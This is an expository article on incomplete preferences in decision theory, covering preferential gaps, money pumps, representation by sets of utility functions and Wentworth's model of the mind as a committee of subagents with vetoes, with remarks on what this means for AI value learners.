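# Incomplete preferences, sets of utility functions and the mind as a committee of subagents

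## What it means for a preference to be missing

A preference is a comparison between options, such as preferring tea to coffee. Decision theory, the field of economics and philosophy that studies how agents choose and how they ought to, usually assumes that an agent's preferences rank all its options, so that given any two, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. An agent has incomplete preferences if, for some pairs of options, it neither prefers one to the other nor is indifferent between them.

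Missing preferences matter to anyone who wants a machine to act on a person's wishes. A value learner is a system that infers what a person wants from their choices or answers and acts on the result. Its designers usually assume that a single reward function, a rule that gives each outcome a number, underlies the person's behavior, so learning the person's values means finding those numbers. If some of the person's preferences are missing, no single reward function can represent them. It is then unclear what the system should look for, or what any numbers it produced would mean.

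### Telling a gap from indifference

Formally, a preference relation is the collection of all facts of the form "the agent likes X at least as much as Y". The agent prefers X to Y if she likes X at least as much as Y but not Y at least as much as X. She is indifferent between them if she likes each at least as much as the other. The definitions also allow a case in which she likes neither at least as much as the other, which Gustafsson (2022) calls a preferential gap in *Money-Pump Arguments*, a book that defends the standard theory. The options may be sure things or lotteries, where a lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each.

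*Comparative Incompleteness* (Karni and Vierø, 2022) gives the example of a patient choosing between two treatments. Treatment A should add 20 years to her life at 70 percent quality of life, and treatment B should add 15 years at 90 percent. She may well prefer neither to the other. Multiplying years by quality gives 14 for A and 13.5 for B, but that settles the question only for a patient who already accepts the rate at which the calculation trades length of life against quality, and this patient cannot decide on a rate.

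We can tell whether she is indifferent between A and B or has a gap by changing one of the options slightly. Let A- be treatment A with a $100 fee. She prefers A to A-, since they differ only in the fee. If she were indifferent between A and B, she would therefore prefer B to A-. If she still can't rank A- against B, she has a gap. Making her choose between A and B would not distinguish the two cases, because she has to leave the clinic with some treatment and can pick one without preferring it.

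This is the sweetening test. Gustafsson calls a worsened copy of an option a souring and an improved copy a sweetening. The copy must be certain to be worse, or better, in some respect the agent cares about and otherwise the same. A $100 rebate on treatment A would work as well as a fee. An indifferent patient would choose A with the rebate, while a patient with a gap might still prefer neither treatment.

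Without the test, the distinction between indifference and a gap would have no practical content, since both are ways of preferring neither option. Gustafsson points out that if an agent meets every demand of the standard theory, relabelling all her indifference as gaps makes her no easier to exploit. He therefore makes surviving at least some small change to one of the options part of what a gap means. If even the tiniest change would settle the choice, he treats the agent as indifferent.

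Gaps also have limits. If the fee for treatment A rose to a million dollars, the patient would probably prefer B. Karni and Vierø use these limits to measure the size of a gap. For a given lottery, they take all the sure sums of money that the agent neither prefers to the lottery nor likes less, and subtract the lowest from the highest. Suppose a person prefers any sum above $48 to a coin flip for $100, prefers the coin flip to any sum below $35, and cannot rank the flip against anything in between. Her measure is $13. If she could rank every lottery against every sum of money, the range would be a single sum and the measure would be zero.

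An agent can have preferences between options she has never compared. On Gustafsson's account, a preference is a disposition to arrive at a certain ranking if one were to compare the options. He compares this to a calculator, which can work out a sum without having the answer stored. So a patient who has never heard of two treatments may still have a preference between them. Her preference is missing if comparing them would leave her without a ranking.

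### Why one utility function cannot fit

A utility function u gives each option a number, and it represents an agent's preferences if she likes X at least as much as Y exactly when u(X) is at least as great as u(Y). The patient prefers A to A- and ranks B against neither. No u can represent that:

1. She prefers A to A-, so u(A) > u(A-).
2. She prefers neither of A and B, so u(A) = u(B).
3. She prefers neither of A- and B, so u(A-) = u(B), which makes u(A) equal to u(A-) and contradicts line 1.

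You can't represent a missing preference by assigning each option a single number, however you choose the numbers. Of any two numbers, either one is greater, which represents a preference, or they are equal, which represents indifference.

A value learner that fits a single utility function to this patient will attribute to her a preference she lacks. Suppose it correctly accounts for the fee, so that u(A) is greater than u(A-). Then u(B) can equal at most one of the two, so the function must rank B strictly above or below the other. If u(B) falls in between, the function ranks A over B and B over A-, but the patient holds neither preference. A system using this function could confidently turn down treatment A- for her in favour of B, with no basis for doing so. One way to avoid this is to use a set of utility functions, as Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok do in *Expected Utility Theory without the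 Completeness Axiom*.

### The theorem behind the single number

The main reason for expecting a single function in the first place is a theorem that John von Neumann, a mathematician, and Oskar Morgenstern, an economist, published in the 1940s in their founding work on game theory. It concerns preferences over lotteries. The expected utility of a lottery is the sum, over its outcomes, of each outcome's probability times its utility. The theorem holds that an agent's preferences satisfy four axioms if and only if there is a utility function on outcomes such that she likes lottery X at least as much as lottery Y exactly when X has at least as great an expected utility. In a common modern form, the axioms are these:

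- Completeness: for any lotteries X and Y, the agent likes X at least as much as Y, or Y at least as much as X.
- Transitivity: if she likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then she likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if she prefers X to Y, then she prefers a mixture that yields X with probability p and Z otherwise to the same mixture with Y in place of X, for any Z and any p strictly between 0 and 1.
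- Continuity: if she prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some mixture of X and Z is good enough that she prefers it to Y, and some other mixture of X and Z is bad enough that she prefers Y to it.

A missing preference violates completeness but need not violate the other axioms. The patient's one firm preference, for A over A-, is consistent with transitivity, independence and continuity. But by the theorem, preferences have an expected-utility function only if they satisfy all four axioms, so the patient's do not have one.

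The way von Neumann and Morgenstern arrive at their numbers shows what completeness is doing. Take three outcomes the agent ranks in order, and give the best a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. To find the utility of the middle one, offer it against a lottery between the best and the worst, and adjust the odds until she is exactly indifferent. The probability of the best outcome at that point is the utility of the middle one. (The 1 and the 0 are arbitrary, like the fixed points on a thermometer, and a different pair would yield an equally good scale.)

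The method needs a point of exact indifference. The game theorist Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, describes a person who may not have one. He prefers a cup of cocoa to a lottery with a 75 percent chance of coffee and a 25 percent chance of tea. With the odds reversed, he prefers the lottery. His preference changes somewhere between these odds, but he is unwilling to say where. On a scale with tea at 1 and coffee at 0, his cocoa is worth more than 0.25 and less than 0.75, and his preferences may not narrow that range any further. Completeness is the assumption that an exact value always exists.

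Von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves had doubts about completeness. In a passage from the 1953 edition of their book, quoted in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2021), they thought it "very dubious" whether an idealization that treats completeness as valid is "appropriate or even convenient". Aumann went further. He thought all the axioms inaccurate as descriptions of how people behave, which is a weak objection to a theory of how they ought to behave, but he found completeness "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint". Someone whose preferences run in a circle has plausibly made a mistake, but it is much harder to say what mistake the cocoa drinker has made. A complete ranking must cover some choices he will never face and others too complex for him to have any honest view, so it is unclear why rationality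 should require one.

Gustafsson's calculator example answers part of this, since the drinker need not have worked out every comparison beforehand. But it doesn't cover the case in which he works through a comparison and still reaches no ranking.

### Dominated strategies and money pumps

Defenders of the axioms reply that an agent who violates them can end up following a dominated strategy, which is a course of action that ends in an outcome she likes less than another she could have had. A money pump is a series of offers that leads her to such an outcome, typically one where she has paid for something she could have kept for free.

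Gustafsson opens his book with a money pump set in 1955. A dean has offered a candidate a full professorship at $5,000. The candidate would rather have an assistant professorship at $6,000, because it pays a lot more. But she prefers an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant post, because it carries more prestige for slightly less money, and she prefers the full professorship to the associate post for the same reason. She pays the dean $20 to swap the full professorship for the assistant post, another $20 to swap that for the associate post, and another $20 to get the full professorship back. She now holds the contract she began with and is $60 poorer, and the dean can repeat the trades. Her preferences form a cycle, which violates the axiom of transitivity.

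As Gustafsson grants, the story proves little as it stands. An agent may lose money to someone who knows more than she does even if nothing is wrong with her preferences. If the candidate knew all three offers in advance, she could see that taking the associate post would lead her to pay for the full professorship, and she would stop at the assistant post.

So the dean rearranges the offers. He first asks for a small fee to go away. If the candidate refuses, he will offer to swap her full professorship for the associate post, and if she refuses that too, for the assistant post, after which he will make no more offers. She knows all this and reasons backward. At the last offer she would take the assistant post, since she prefers it to the full professorship. The middle offer is therefore a choice between the associate and assistant posts, and she would take the associate post. So if she refuses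 the fee, she will end up as an associate professor. She would rather be a full professor with slightly less money, so she pays to keep the contract she already has. She pays because of her foresight, which protected her in the original story.

A money pump like this one is forcing because the agent's preferences, together with her foresight, require her to go along at every step. In a non-forcing money pump, her preferences permit every step but don't require all of them. The patient is open to a non-forcing pump. Because she does not rank B against either A or A-, she may swap treatment A for B and then B for A-, though she isn't required to make either swap. If she makes both, she ends up with a treatment she likes less than the one she gave up.

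Writers disagree about whether that possibility is a reason to think gaps irrational, or to expect capable agents not to have them. Some decision theorists accept gaps and work with sets of utility functions, and some writers on AI alignment treat each function in the set as a subagent, a part of the mind that can veto changes. Gustafsson argues that a forcing pump against gaps exists after all. Another argument is that the subagents would do better to strike a bargain, and would end up as a single utility function. Defenders of gaps answer that an agent can keep them and avoid every dominated outcome if it takes account of the options it has already turned down. It is an open question whether an agent that does this for long enough still has gaps that show in its behaviour, and that a value learner could therefore detect.

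## Representing gaps by a set of utility functions

We can represent the patient's preferences with two numbers for each option, but not with one. Suppose she has not decided how heavily quality of life should count. One scale multiplies years by quality, which gives 14 for treatment A and 13.5 for treatment B. Another multiplies by quality twice, which gives 9.8 for A and 12.15 for B. Suppose the $100 fee lowers A's score by 0.1 on each scale, so A- scores 13.9 and 9.7. Suppose also that she likes one option at least as much as another exactly when it scores at least as high on both scales. She then prefers A to A-, because A scores higher on both. She has a gap between B and each of the other two, because B scores lower than both on the first scale and higher on the second.

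A set U of utility functions represents an agent's preferences in this way if, for any lotteries X and Y:

X is at least as good as Y if and only if E_X[u] ≥ E_Y[u] for every u in U.

Here E_X[u] is the expected utility of X under u. Economists call this a multi-utility representation. The agent prefers X to Y if X does at least as well on every function in U and better on at least one. She is indifferent if they tie on every function, and she has a gap if X does better on one function and Y does better on another. If U has only one member, gaps are impossible and the formula reduces to von Neumann and Morgenstern's.

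### The theorem

Dubra and colleagues found the conditions under which such a set exists. They assume that the possible prizes form a compact metric space. A metric space is a collection with a distance between any two members, and it is compact if every infinite sequence of members has a subsequence that closes in on some member. Any finite list of prizes qualifies, and so do all the sums of money from zero to a million dollars. Sums of money without an upper limit do not. A lottery is any probability distribution over the prizes. The agent's preferences must satisfy these axioms:

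- Transitivity, as in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, and reflexivity: she likes every lottery at least as much as itself.
- Independence: she likes X at least as much as Y if and only if she likes a mixture of X and Z at least as much as the same mixture of Y and Z.
- Closedness: if lotteries X1, X2, X3 and so on approach X, lotteries Y1, Y2, Y3 and so on approach Y, and she likes each Xn at least as much as Yn, then she likes X at least as much as Y. (Lotteries approach a limit if the expected value of every continuous function of the prize does.)

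A preference relation satisfies these axioms if and only if some nonempty set of continuous utility functions represents it.

Closedness replaces the von Neumann and Morgenstern continuity axiom, which an agent with gaps can violate. Suppose an agent has two utility functions. The best outcome scores 1 on both, the worst scores 0 on both, and a middle outcome scores 0 on the first and 1 on the second. She prefers the best to the middle and the middle to the worst. Continuity requires that she prefer some mixture of the best and the worst to the middle outcome. A mixture that gives the best outcome with probability p scores p on both functions, so for any p below 1 it scores lower than the middle outcome on the second function. McCarthy and colleagues show that whenever an agent compares options score by score in this way, continuity holds only if there is a single score.

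### Why the theorem holds

A lottery over a finite list of outcomes is a list of probabilities, one for each outcome. Moving from lottery Y to lottery X shifts probability from some outcomes to others. By independence, whether a shift is an improvement depends only on its direction. If moving 10 percentage points from tea to coffee improves one lottery, then moving 5 points, or 20, improves any lottery that gives tea at least that much probability.

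A shift counts as an improvement if the agent likes the result at least as much as the starting point. Stretching or shrinking an improvement gives another improvement, so the set of improvements is a cone. By transitivity, one improvement followed by another is also an improvement, so the cone is convex. By closedness, the cone contains its boundary.

For any direction outside a closed convex cone, the separating hyperplane theorem gives a flat sheet through the origin with the whole cone on one side and that direction on the other. Each sheet corresponds to a utility function, and the directions on the cone's side are those along which that function's expected value does not fall. Each utility function in the set therefore defines a half-space that contains the cone. A direction lies in all of these half-spaces if and only if it lies in the cone, which is the formula of the representation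 theorem.

A gap is a direction that, like its opposite, lies outside the cone. If the agent's preferences are complete, she has no gaps, so for every direction either it or its opposite is an improvement. The cone must then be a half-space (or the whole space, if she is indifferent between all lotteries), and one utility function is enough to represent her preferences.

Leonetti (2022), in *Expected Multi-Utility Representations of Preferences over Lotteries*, points out that several proofs in this literature follow the same route, and that the hard part is showing that the cone is closed. The shape of the cone also determines how many functions are needed. With three outcomes the directions fill a plane, and a wedge in a plane has two edges, so two functions are enough. With four outcomes the cone can be round, like an ice-cream cone, and then no finite set of functions is enough, because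 a round cone can't be formed from a finite number of flat sides.

### Three holidays and a coin

Suppose someone choosing a holiday can't decide whether she wants quiet or company. Option a is a mountain cabin, b is a city festival, and c is a seaside town with a little of each. The function u1 scores quiet and u2 scores company.

| Option | u1 | u2 |
|---|---|---|
| a (cabin) | 1 | 0 |
| b (festival) | 0 | 1 |
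| c (seaside town) | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Even chance of a or b | 0.5 | 0.5 |

She doesn't rank any two of the three holidays, since in each pair one does better on u1 and the other on u2. Yet she prefers the coin flip between a and b to the seaside town, because the flip scores 0.5 on both functions and the town scores 0.4. A gamble that gives the cabin with probability p and b otherwise scores p on u1 and 1 - p on u2, so she prefers it to the town for any p from 0.4 to 0.6 and has a gap for any other p.

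She prefers the coin flip to the seaside town, even though she prefers neither of its possible outcomes, the cabin and the festival, to the town. On either utility function, she gains 0.6 if the coin falls one way and loses 0.4 if it falls the other, so the flip is a good bet however she resolves her indecision. Evren (2012), in *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations*, notes that the economists Manzini and Mariotti, who represent preferences by intervals of utility, adopt an axiom that rules out this pattern.

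### How far the preferences determine the set

Dubra and colleagues also proved a uniqueness result. Two sets U and V represent the same preferences if and only if ⟨U⟩ = ⟨V⟩, where ⟨U⟩ is the smallest closed convex cone that contains every function in U and every constant function. You can therefore multiply any function in the set by a positive number, add a constant to it, or include sums and limits of functions already in the set without changing the preferences.

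The average of the two holiday functions, u3, scores a at 0.5, b at 0.5 and c at 0.4. If X does at least as well as Y on u1 and on u2, it does at least as well on their average, so adding u3 to the set imposes no new condition. But u3 alone would represent a different person, who is indifferent between the cabin and the festival and prefers both to the seaside town.

We can also add every weighted average of u1 and u2, then delete u1 and u2. The remaining functions still represent the same preferences, because if X does worse than Y on u1, it also does worse on some average that puts nearly all its weight on u1, and likewise for u2. So the set need not contain a function for pure quiet or pure company, even though we built the example from those two.

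The preferences do determine how far the set extends. Its two edges are u1 and u2, up to scale and an added constant, and a set of averages that stopped short of either edge would rank some pairs of options that the person leaves unranked. The relative sizes of u1 and u2 mean nothing, because multiplying u1 by 100 changes none of the preferences. The representation therefore does not determine whether this person cares more about quiet or about company.

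### From one function to many

Aumann had used a single utility function in 1962, and so obtained a weaker result. His function gives X a higher expected utility than Y whenever the agent prefers X to Y, and gives them equal expected utilities whenever she is indifferent. But it may also give X a higher expected utility when she neither prefers one to the other nor is indifferent between them. In the holiday example, u3 is such a function. It ranks the coin flip above the seaside town, as she does, but it also ranks the cabin above the seaside town, though she has no preference between those two.

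One such function is enough to guide a choice, because the agent prefers nothing else on the menu to the option with the highest score. But no one could tell from u3 alone where her gaps are. Aumann published a correction in 1964 because one of his theorems was false as stated. The theorem holds if a finite number of linear functions define the preferences, or under stronger versions of his continuity assumption.

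A set of functions can capture the gaps that a single function cannot, but some functions in the set may tie two lotteries that the agent does rank. She prefers a gamble with a 40 percent chance of the cabin and a 60 percent chance of the festival to the seaside town, but both score 0.4 on u1. Someone who maximized u1 alone might therefore take the seaside town. We can fix this by replacing each function in the set with an endless series consisting of the original plus a tenth of an Aumann function such as u3, the original plus a hundredth of it, and so on. Each new function respects all her strict preferences, and because the added part becomes as small as we like, the new set as a whole fills in none of her gaps. McCarthy and colleagues prove that a representing set whose members all respect every strict preference exists if and only if a representing set and an Aumann function both exist.

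The idea of representing incomplete preferences by a set of functions is older than the theorem for lotteries. Von Neumann and Morgenstern imagined a utility with several components but did not develop the idea. McCarthy and colleagues credit the general concept to Ok (2002), who uses a utility with several components to represent preferences that are "not too incomplete" in *Utility representation of an incomplete preference relation*. Bosi, Estevan and Zuanon (2024), in *Partial Representations of Orderings*, trace the concept to earlier work by the mathematician Vladimir Levin.

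Both lines of work concern choice without risk, so there are no mixtures of options. Evren and Ok (2011), in *On the multi-utility representation of preference relations*, showed that any reflexive and transitive preferences then have a representing set. The set is easy to build. For each option Z, define a function that gives 1 to every option the agent likes at least as much as Z, and 0 to the rest. If she likes X at least as much as Y, then by transitivity every function that gives Y a 1 also gives X a 1. If she doesn't, the function for Y gives Y a 1 and X a 0.

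The construction uses as many functions as there are options, and it is harder to represent the preferences with only a few. Suppose there are three plain options, x1, x2 and x3, and three fancy ones, y1, y2 and y3. The agent prefers each fancy option to the two plain ones with a different number, and has a gap between every other pair. Because of the gap between x1 and y1, some function must put x1 above y1, and likewise for x2 and y2 and for x3 and y3. No function can do this for two of these pairs at once. If x1 scored above y1 and x2 above y2, then x1 would score above itself, because y1 scores at least as high as x2 and y2 at least as high as x1. So she needs three functions, one for each pair. Candeal (2024), in *Finite multi-utility representable preferences and Pareto orderings*, uses a six-option example with this structure, and an infinite version that no finite set of functions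 can represent. He shows that, for a countable collection of options, a finite set exists exactly when the preferences are what a finite number of complete rankings have in common.

### Undecided tastes and undecided beliefs

In all these cases the agent knows the probabilities but is undecided about what she values. An agent might also be undecided about the probabilities while knowing what she values. Economists model this with Anscombe and Aumann's framework, in which an option assigns a lottery to each state of the world, such as rain or no rain, and the probabilities of the states are not given.

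Bewley (1986), in *Knightian Decision Theory*, dropped completeness from that framework. In his model the agent has one utility function and a set of probability distributions, and she prefers one option to another if its expected utility is greater under every distribution in the set. Suppose she thinks the chance that a bill will pass is between 30 and 50 percent, and someone offers her a ticket that pays $100 if it does. She prefers the ticket to a lottery with a known 25 percent chance of $100, and a lottery with a known 55 percent chance to the ticket. She has a gap between the ticket and a lottery with a known 40 percent chance. Karni and Vierø measure the size of a gap in belief by the difference between the highest and lowest probabilities, here 20 percentage points. They prove that in models of this kind this measure does not depend on the prizes or on the agent's attitude to risk.

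The sweetening test cannot distinguish the two sources, since a slightly larger prize may leave either kind of gap open. News about the bill's progress could close the gap over the ticket, but it would not help someone torn between quiet and company. A value learner would need to know which kind of gap it faced before deciding whether to offer more information. In *Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty*, Ok, Ortoleva and Riella (2012) give axioms for the model with one belief and many utility functions. They also show that, given independence and continuity, a partial form of completeness characterizes the preferences that fit either that model or Bewley's.

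A person can be undecided about both, and then averaging is no longer harmless. Suppose the prizes are a holiday, worth 1, a bicycle, and nothing, worth 0. On one view that she takes seriously, the chance of rain is 0.9 and the bicycle is worth 0.9. On another, both figures are 0.1. Offer her two gambles:

- F gives a 50 percent chance of a voucher for the bicycle that is valid only if it rains, and a 10 percent chance of the holiday.
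- G gives a 25 percent chance of a voucher for the holiday that is valid only if it rains, and a 25 percent chance of the bicycle.

| View | Chance of rain | Value of bicycle | F | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.505 | 0.45 |
| Second | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.105 | 0.05 |
| Halfway | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.225 | 0.25 |

F is better than G on both views, so she prefers F, but G is better on the halfway view. Adding the halfway view to the set would therefore remove her preference for F. This happens because expected utility multiplies a probability by a value, and the product of two averages is not the average of two products.

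Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (1995), in *A Representation of Partially Ordered Preferences*, report a general theorem about two people who differ in both their probabilities and their utilities but rank at least one pair of prizes the same way. The only pairs of a probability distribution and a utility function that respect every strict preference they share are the two they began with, so no compromise between them is possible. If they had the same probabilities, any average of their utility functions would respect their shared strict preferences, and if they had the same utilities, any average of their probabilities would.

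One way around the theorem is to let the value of a prize depend on the weather. Averaging the two views' expected utilities, rather than averaging their probabilities and utilities separately, gives F a score of 0.305 and G a score of 0.25, which is the right order. But this average corresponds to a 0.5 chance of rain and a bicycle worth 0.82 if it rains and 0.18 if it stays dry, neither of which is its value on either view. In *The shape of incomplete preferences*, Nau drops the requirement that a prize have the same value in every state and derives a representation by convex sets of pairs of probabilities and state-dependent utilities. A learner that averaged its candidate models of a person's beliefs and values separately could overrule her preferences even where all the candidates agree on them.

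### Where the theorem stops

Dubra and colleagues asked whether a weaker axiom could replace closedness. One candidate is mixture continuity: if the agent prefers every mixture of X and Y to Z, however small the share of X, then she likes Y at least as much as Z. Mixture continuity can replace closedness when there are finitely many outcomes. McCarthy and colleagues extend this result to any space of lotteries with countably many independent directions, which covers lotteries that each have finitely many possible prizes drawn from an infinite numbered list. They also show that on every space with uncountably many independent directions, some preferences satisfy independence and mixture continuity but have no representing set.

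Their counterexample starts from one direction, d0, and uncountably many others. For every finite group of n of the others, d0 plus 1/n² times the sum of the group counts as an improvement. So does anything obtained from these improvements by adding them or multiplying them by positive numbers, and nothing else does. Then d0 alone is not an improvement, because every improvement includes some of the other directions.

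A representing set would need a function that falls along d0, say by 1, and does not fall along any of the improvements. That function would have to rise by a total of at least n² along every group of n directions. But the rise along each direction is finite and there are uncountably many directions, so infinitely many of the rises must be less than some fixed number, say 1,000. Any 2,000 of those add up to less than 2 million, but the total must be at least 4 million, so no such function exists. For any set of functions, d0 would therefore count as an improvement on every function in the set, although the agent does not regard it as one. The argument fails if the directions can be put in a numbered list, because the function could then rise by 2 along the first, 4 along the second, 6 along the third and so on, which always gives a large enough total.

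Dubra and colleagues avoid the problem by using the distances between prizes. Their closedness axiom constrains how the agent ranks a prize of $5.00 if she has preferences about prizes of $5.01, $5.001 and so on. In their setting, mixture continuity is too weak as soon as there are infinitely many prizes. An axiom of intermediate strength requires that the lotteries at least as good as a given one, and those at most as good, each form a closed set. When McCarthy and colleagues wrote, nobody knew whether this axiom was strong enough in that setting. They show that it is not strong enough on lottery spaces in general, and they leave open whether closedness is.

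They offer a sufficient condition, which they call countable domination. Say that one preference outweighs another if the second difference in value is at most some finite multiple of the first. Countable domination holds if there is a countable list of preferences such that every preference the agent has is outweighed by one on the list. Together with mixture continuity, it guarantees that a set of utility functions represents her preferences. The condition is not necessary. An agent who compares infinitely long lists of numbers entry by entry violates it, yet a set with one utility function for each entry represents her preferences.

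These limits matter little for a person or machine that distinguishes a finite number of outcomes, however large. For such an agent, transitivity and independence are the demanding axioms. Leonetti shows that representing preferences that satisfy independence but not transitivity requires a family of sets of utility functions, so using a single set assumes that the preferences are transitive.

### What a representation leaves out

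A representing set describes which lotteries an agent prefers, but not what she will do when she has a gap. The holidaymaker prefers none of the cabin, the festival and the seaside town to any other, so the formula excludes none of them. Evren would exclude the seaside town because a coin flip between the other two would be better, even if no coin flip is on offer. He could point out that no weighted average of u1 and u2 puts the seaside town first, since one of the other two always scores at least 0.5. Bewley instead assumes that the agent keeps what she has unless she prefers something else. Both rules are extra assumptions about behaviour, and the same representing set is compatible with either.

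The formula is the same under different interpretations of the utility functions. Leonetti interprets them as the tastes a person thinks she might come to have, and also gives the example of a car buyer who weighs price, fuel efficiency, safety and style. Evren compares the agent whom Dubra and colleagues describe to a coalition of individuals who change course only if none of them objects.

We therefore can't infer from a representation that a mind has parts. The holidaymaker's preferences fit two functions, or three, or infinitely many weighted averages of the original two without those two themselves. The construction for choice without risk works for any transitive agent and produces one function per option. One such function gives 1 to everything at least as good as a seaside town, and nobody would call that a desire. Treating the functions as subagents requires evidence beyond the agent's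 preferences, such as how she deliberates or how a machine's internal computation divides up.

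## The mind as a committee in which every member has a veto

John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment, thinks that minds with incomplete preferences probably do contain subagents. In *Why Subagents?* (2019), he argues that any agent who cannot be led into wasting resources behaves like a committee of utility maximizers, each able to veto a change. He conjectures that the human mind is roughly such a committee of subagents.

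### From a graph to a committee

Wentworth's example is someone choosing a pizza. She prefers pepperoni, mushroom or both toppings to plain cheese, and she prefers both toppings to either one alone. Between pepperoni and mushroom, she keeps whichever she already has. Her preferences can be drawn as a graph with a dot for each pizza, where she prefers one pizza to another exactly when a path of arrows leads to it from the other. The arrows run from cheese to each single topping, and from each single topping to both. No path runs between pepperoni and mushroom in either direction.

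Wentworth calls preferences consistent if following them never leads back to the starting point. The candidate who paid the dean to swap professorships lost money because her preferences formed a loop. The pizza eater's preferences have no loop, so they are consistent in this sense.

If a graph has no loops, you can list its dots so that every arrow points forward, and then use each dot's place in the list as its utility. One such list is cheese, pepperoni, mushroom, both. Like Aumann's function, it agrees with every preference she has, but it also ranks mushroom above pepperoni, and a list with those two reversed would be just as good. Wentworth's complaint about such functions is that they treat the missing preference as a hidden one that we have yet to discover. Nothing need be hidden. The pizza eater might be a committee of two that acts only by unanimous agreement, in which one member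 wants pepperoni and the other wants mushroom:

| Pizza | Pepperoni member | Mushroom member |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Pepperoni | 1 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The committee gives up the pizza it has only if neither member's score falls. It will swap a cheese pizza for any of the others, and a pizza with one topping for a pizza with both. It won't swap pepperoni for mushroom, because the pepperoni member's score would drop from 1 to 0, and the mushroom member vetoes the reverse swap for the same reason.

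You can build a committee for any finite graph without loops. If there is no route between two options, X and Y, adding an arrow from X to Y can't create a loop, because a loop would need a route from Y back to X. So you can list the options with every arrow pointing forward, and this list gives you a member who ranks Y above X. Adding the opposite arrow instead gives you a member who ranks X above Y. If you do this for every such pair, the members agree on all the preferences the agent has and disagree about every pair she leaves unranked.

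That procedure produces far more members than necessary. The smallest number needed is the order dimension of the graph. Each member can be pictured as an axis and each option as a point in space, placed so that the agent prefers B to A exactly when B is at least as far along every axis and further along at least one. The pizzas need two axes, so their order dimension is two. Wentworth notes that the order dimension is always finite if there are finitely many options, and can be infinite if there are infinitely many.

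A finite committee can still be very large. The earlier example with three plain and three fancy options has order dimension three, which is why it needed three utility functions. By the same reasoning, a thousand plain and a thousand fancy options need a thousand members. A mind that distinguishes an enormous number of situations might therefore need an enormous committee. The committee would be small if all the gaps in the mind's preferences came from a few concerns, like toppings, that bear on many options at once. Human preferences may well have that structure, but the absence of loops doesn't guarantee it.

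### Keeping what one has

A set of utility functions does not determine what an agent does when she has a preferential gap between two options. Under the veto rule, she keeps the option she has. This protects her against the non-forcing money pump, in which the patient swaps treatment A for B and then B for A-. The committee refuses the first swap because it would make one member worse off. Since no accepted swap lowers any member's score, no series of swaps can leave a member worse off than at the start. But the committee may also refuse swaps that would together benefit every member. Wentworth later withdrew his conclusion because the members could do better by bargaining.

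Under the veto rule, a preference gap leads to different choices than indifference does. An indifferent pizza eater would swap pepperoni for mushroom and back for free, and would trade pepperoni for mushroom plus $1. Suppose a committee has one member who values pepperoni at $3 and another who values mushroom at $3, and both also like money. If the committee has pepperoni and you offer mushroom plus $1, the pepperoni member refuses because it would lose $3 of value and gain only $1. If you offer mushroom plus $4, both members gain, so the committee accepts.

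Bewley's inertia assumption, that an agent keeps what she has unless she prefers something else, is a similar rule for agents with gaps in their beliefs. The members of such an agent's committee would all want the same things and disagree only about what is likely.

Neither rule determines which pizza she takes if she has only cheese, since both members would allow either topping. The economists Yusufcan Masatlioglu and Efe Ok dealt with this in a 2005 model of status quo bias, the tendency to stick with what one has. Their agent gives each option several separate scores and one overall score, which rises with the separate ones. If she starts with nothing, she picks the option with the highest overall score. If she already has something, she rules out every option that scores lower than it on any separate score, then picks the one with the highest overall score from what remains. She might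 choose pepperoni when she starts with nothing, yet keep a mushroom pizza that someone has handed her.

This agent has a complete ranking, which you can see in her choices when she starts with nothing. Once she holds something, she behaves like a committee whose members each have a veto. Her refusal to swap is therefore weak evidence that a preference is missing, and a value learner that observed only her refusals could mistake a bias toward what she already holds for an incomplete preference.

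Wentworth's argument leaves out risk, and he calls the extension to uncertainty "a wide-open problem". For gambles considered at a single moment, the theorem of Dubra and colleagues provides a committee in which each function in the set is a member and vetoes any gamble that would lower its expected utility. But to take good gambles, the committee must hold its members to outcomes that they would have vetoed as plain swaps. Suppose the holidaymaker has booked the seaside town, which scores 0.4 with both members. They accept a coin flip between the cabin and the festival, because it gives each member an expected utility of 0.5. If the coin lands on the cabin, the member who wants company drops to 0 and would like to switch back to the town, but the member who wants quiet vetoes the change.

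### Preferences that depend on the past

Wentworth's most ambitious use of gaps is to explain path dependence, where an agent's preferences depend on how she reached her present state. For example, someone might prefer New York to Boston if she has just come from Washington, but Boston to New York if she has just come from Philadelphia. If you draw a dot for each city and an arrow for each preference, the arrows between New York and Boston run both ways, forming a loop.

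Wentworth removes the loop by adding hidden state, a variable inside the agent that an observer looking only at the cities would miss. Here the variable is where she came from. Each city becomes two dots, one for each route, and arrows run only between dots with the same route. The arrow goes from Boston to New York if she came from Washington, and from New York to Boston if she came from Philadelphia. She can't get from "New York, having come from Washington" to "New York, having come from Philadelphia", so no arrow joins those two dots and she has a gap between them. The same procedure works for any agent whose later preferences depend on how it reached a state. Each such state is split in two, and the splitting is repeated until that dependence is gone.

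Two members are enough for the traveller:

| Full state | First member | Second member |
|---|---|---|
| Boston, from Washington | 1 | 3 |
| New York, from Washington | 2 | 4 |
| New York, from Philadelphia | 3 | 1 |
| Boston, from Philadelphia | 4 | 2 |

The two members agree on every choice she will ever face. They disagree only about whether it is better to have come from Washington or from Philadelphia, which she never gets to choose. This committee fits the behaviour as well as the pizza committee did, but the pizza committee's members had recognisable wants, and it would be odd to expect to find these two members in her head.

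Financial markets are a more natural case, because a market consists of separate agents. Suppose two investors have $200 between them. One keeps all her money in shares, and the other keeps half in shares and half in cash. If past price movements have left the first with $150 and the second with $50, together they hold $175 in shares. If the amounts are reversed, they hold $125. The market therefore behaves differently in the two cases, even though prices and total wealth are the same, and no utility function over its total holdings would explain why. The hidden state is the distribution of wealth. The market never chooses between distributions, since no investor will give money away to another, so it has preferential gaps between them.

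Each investor in a market in effect has a veto. The market accepts an outside trade if some way of dividing it up leaves no investor worse off, even if other divisions would hurt someone. Wentworth takes markets to be the standard example of a system that nobody can easily exploit, so they are his best evidence that a system can be efficient without having a single utility function.

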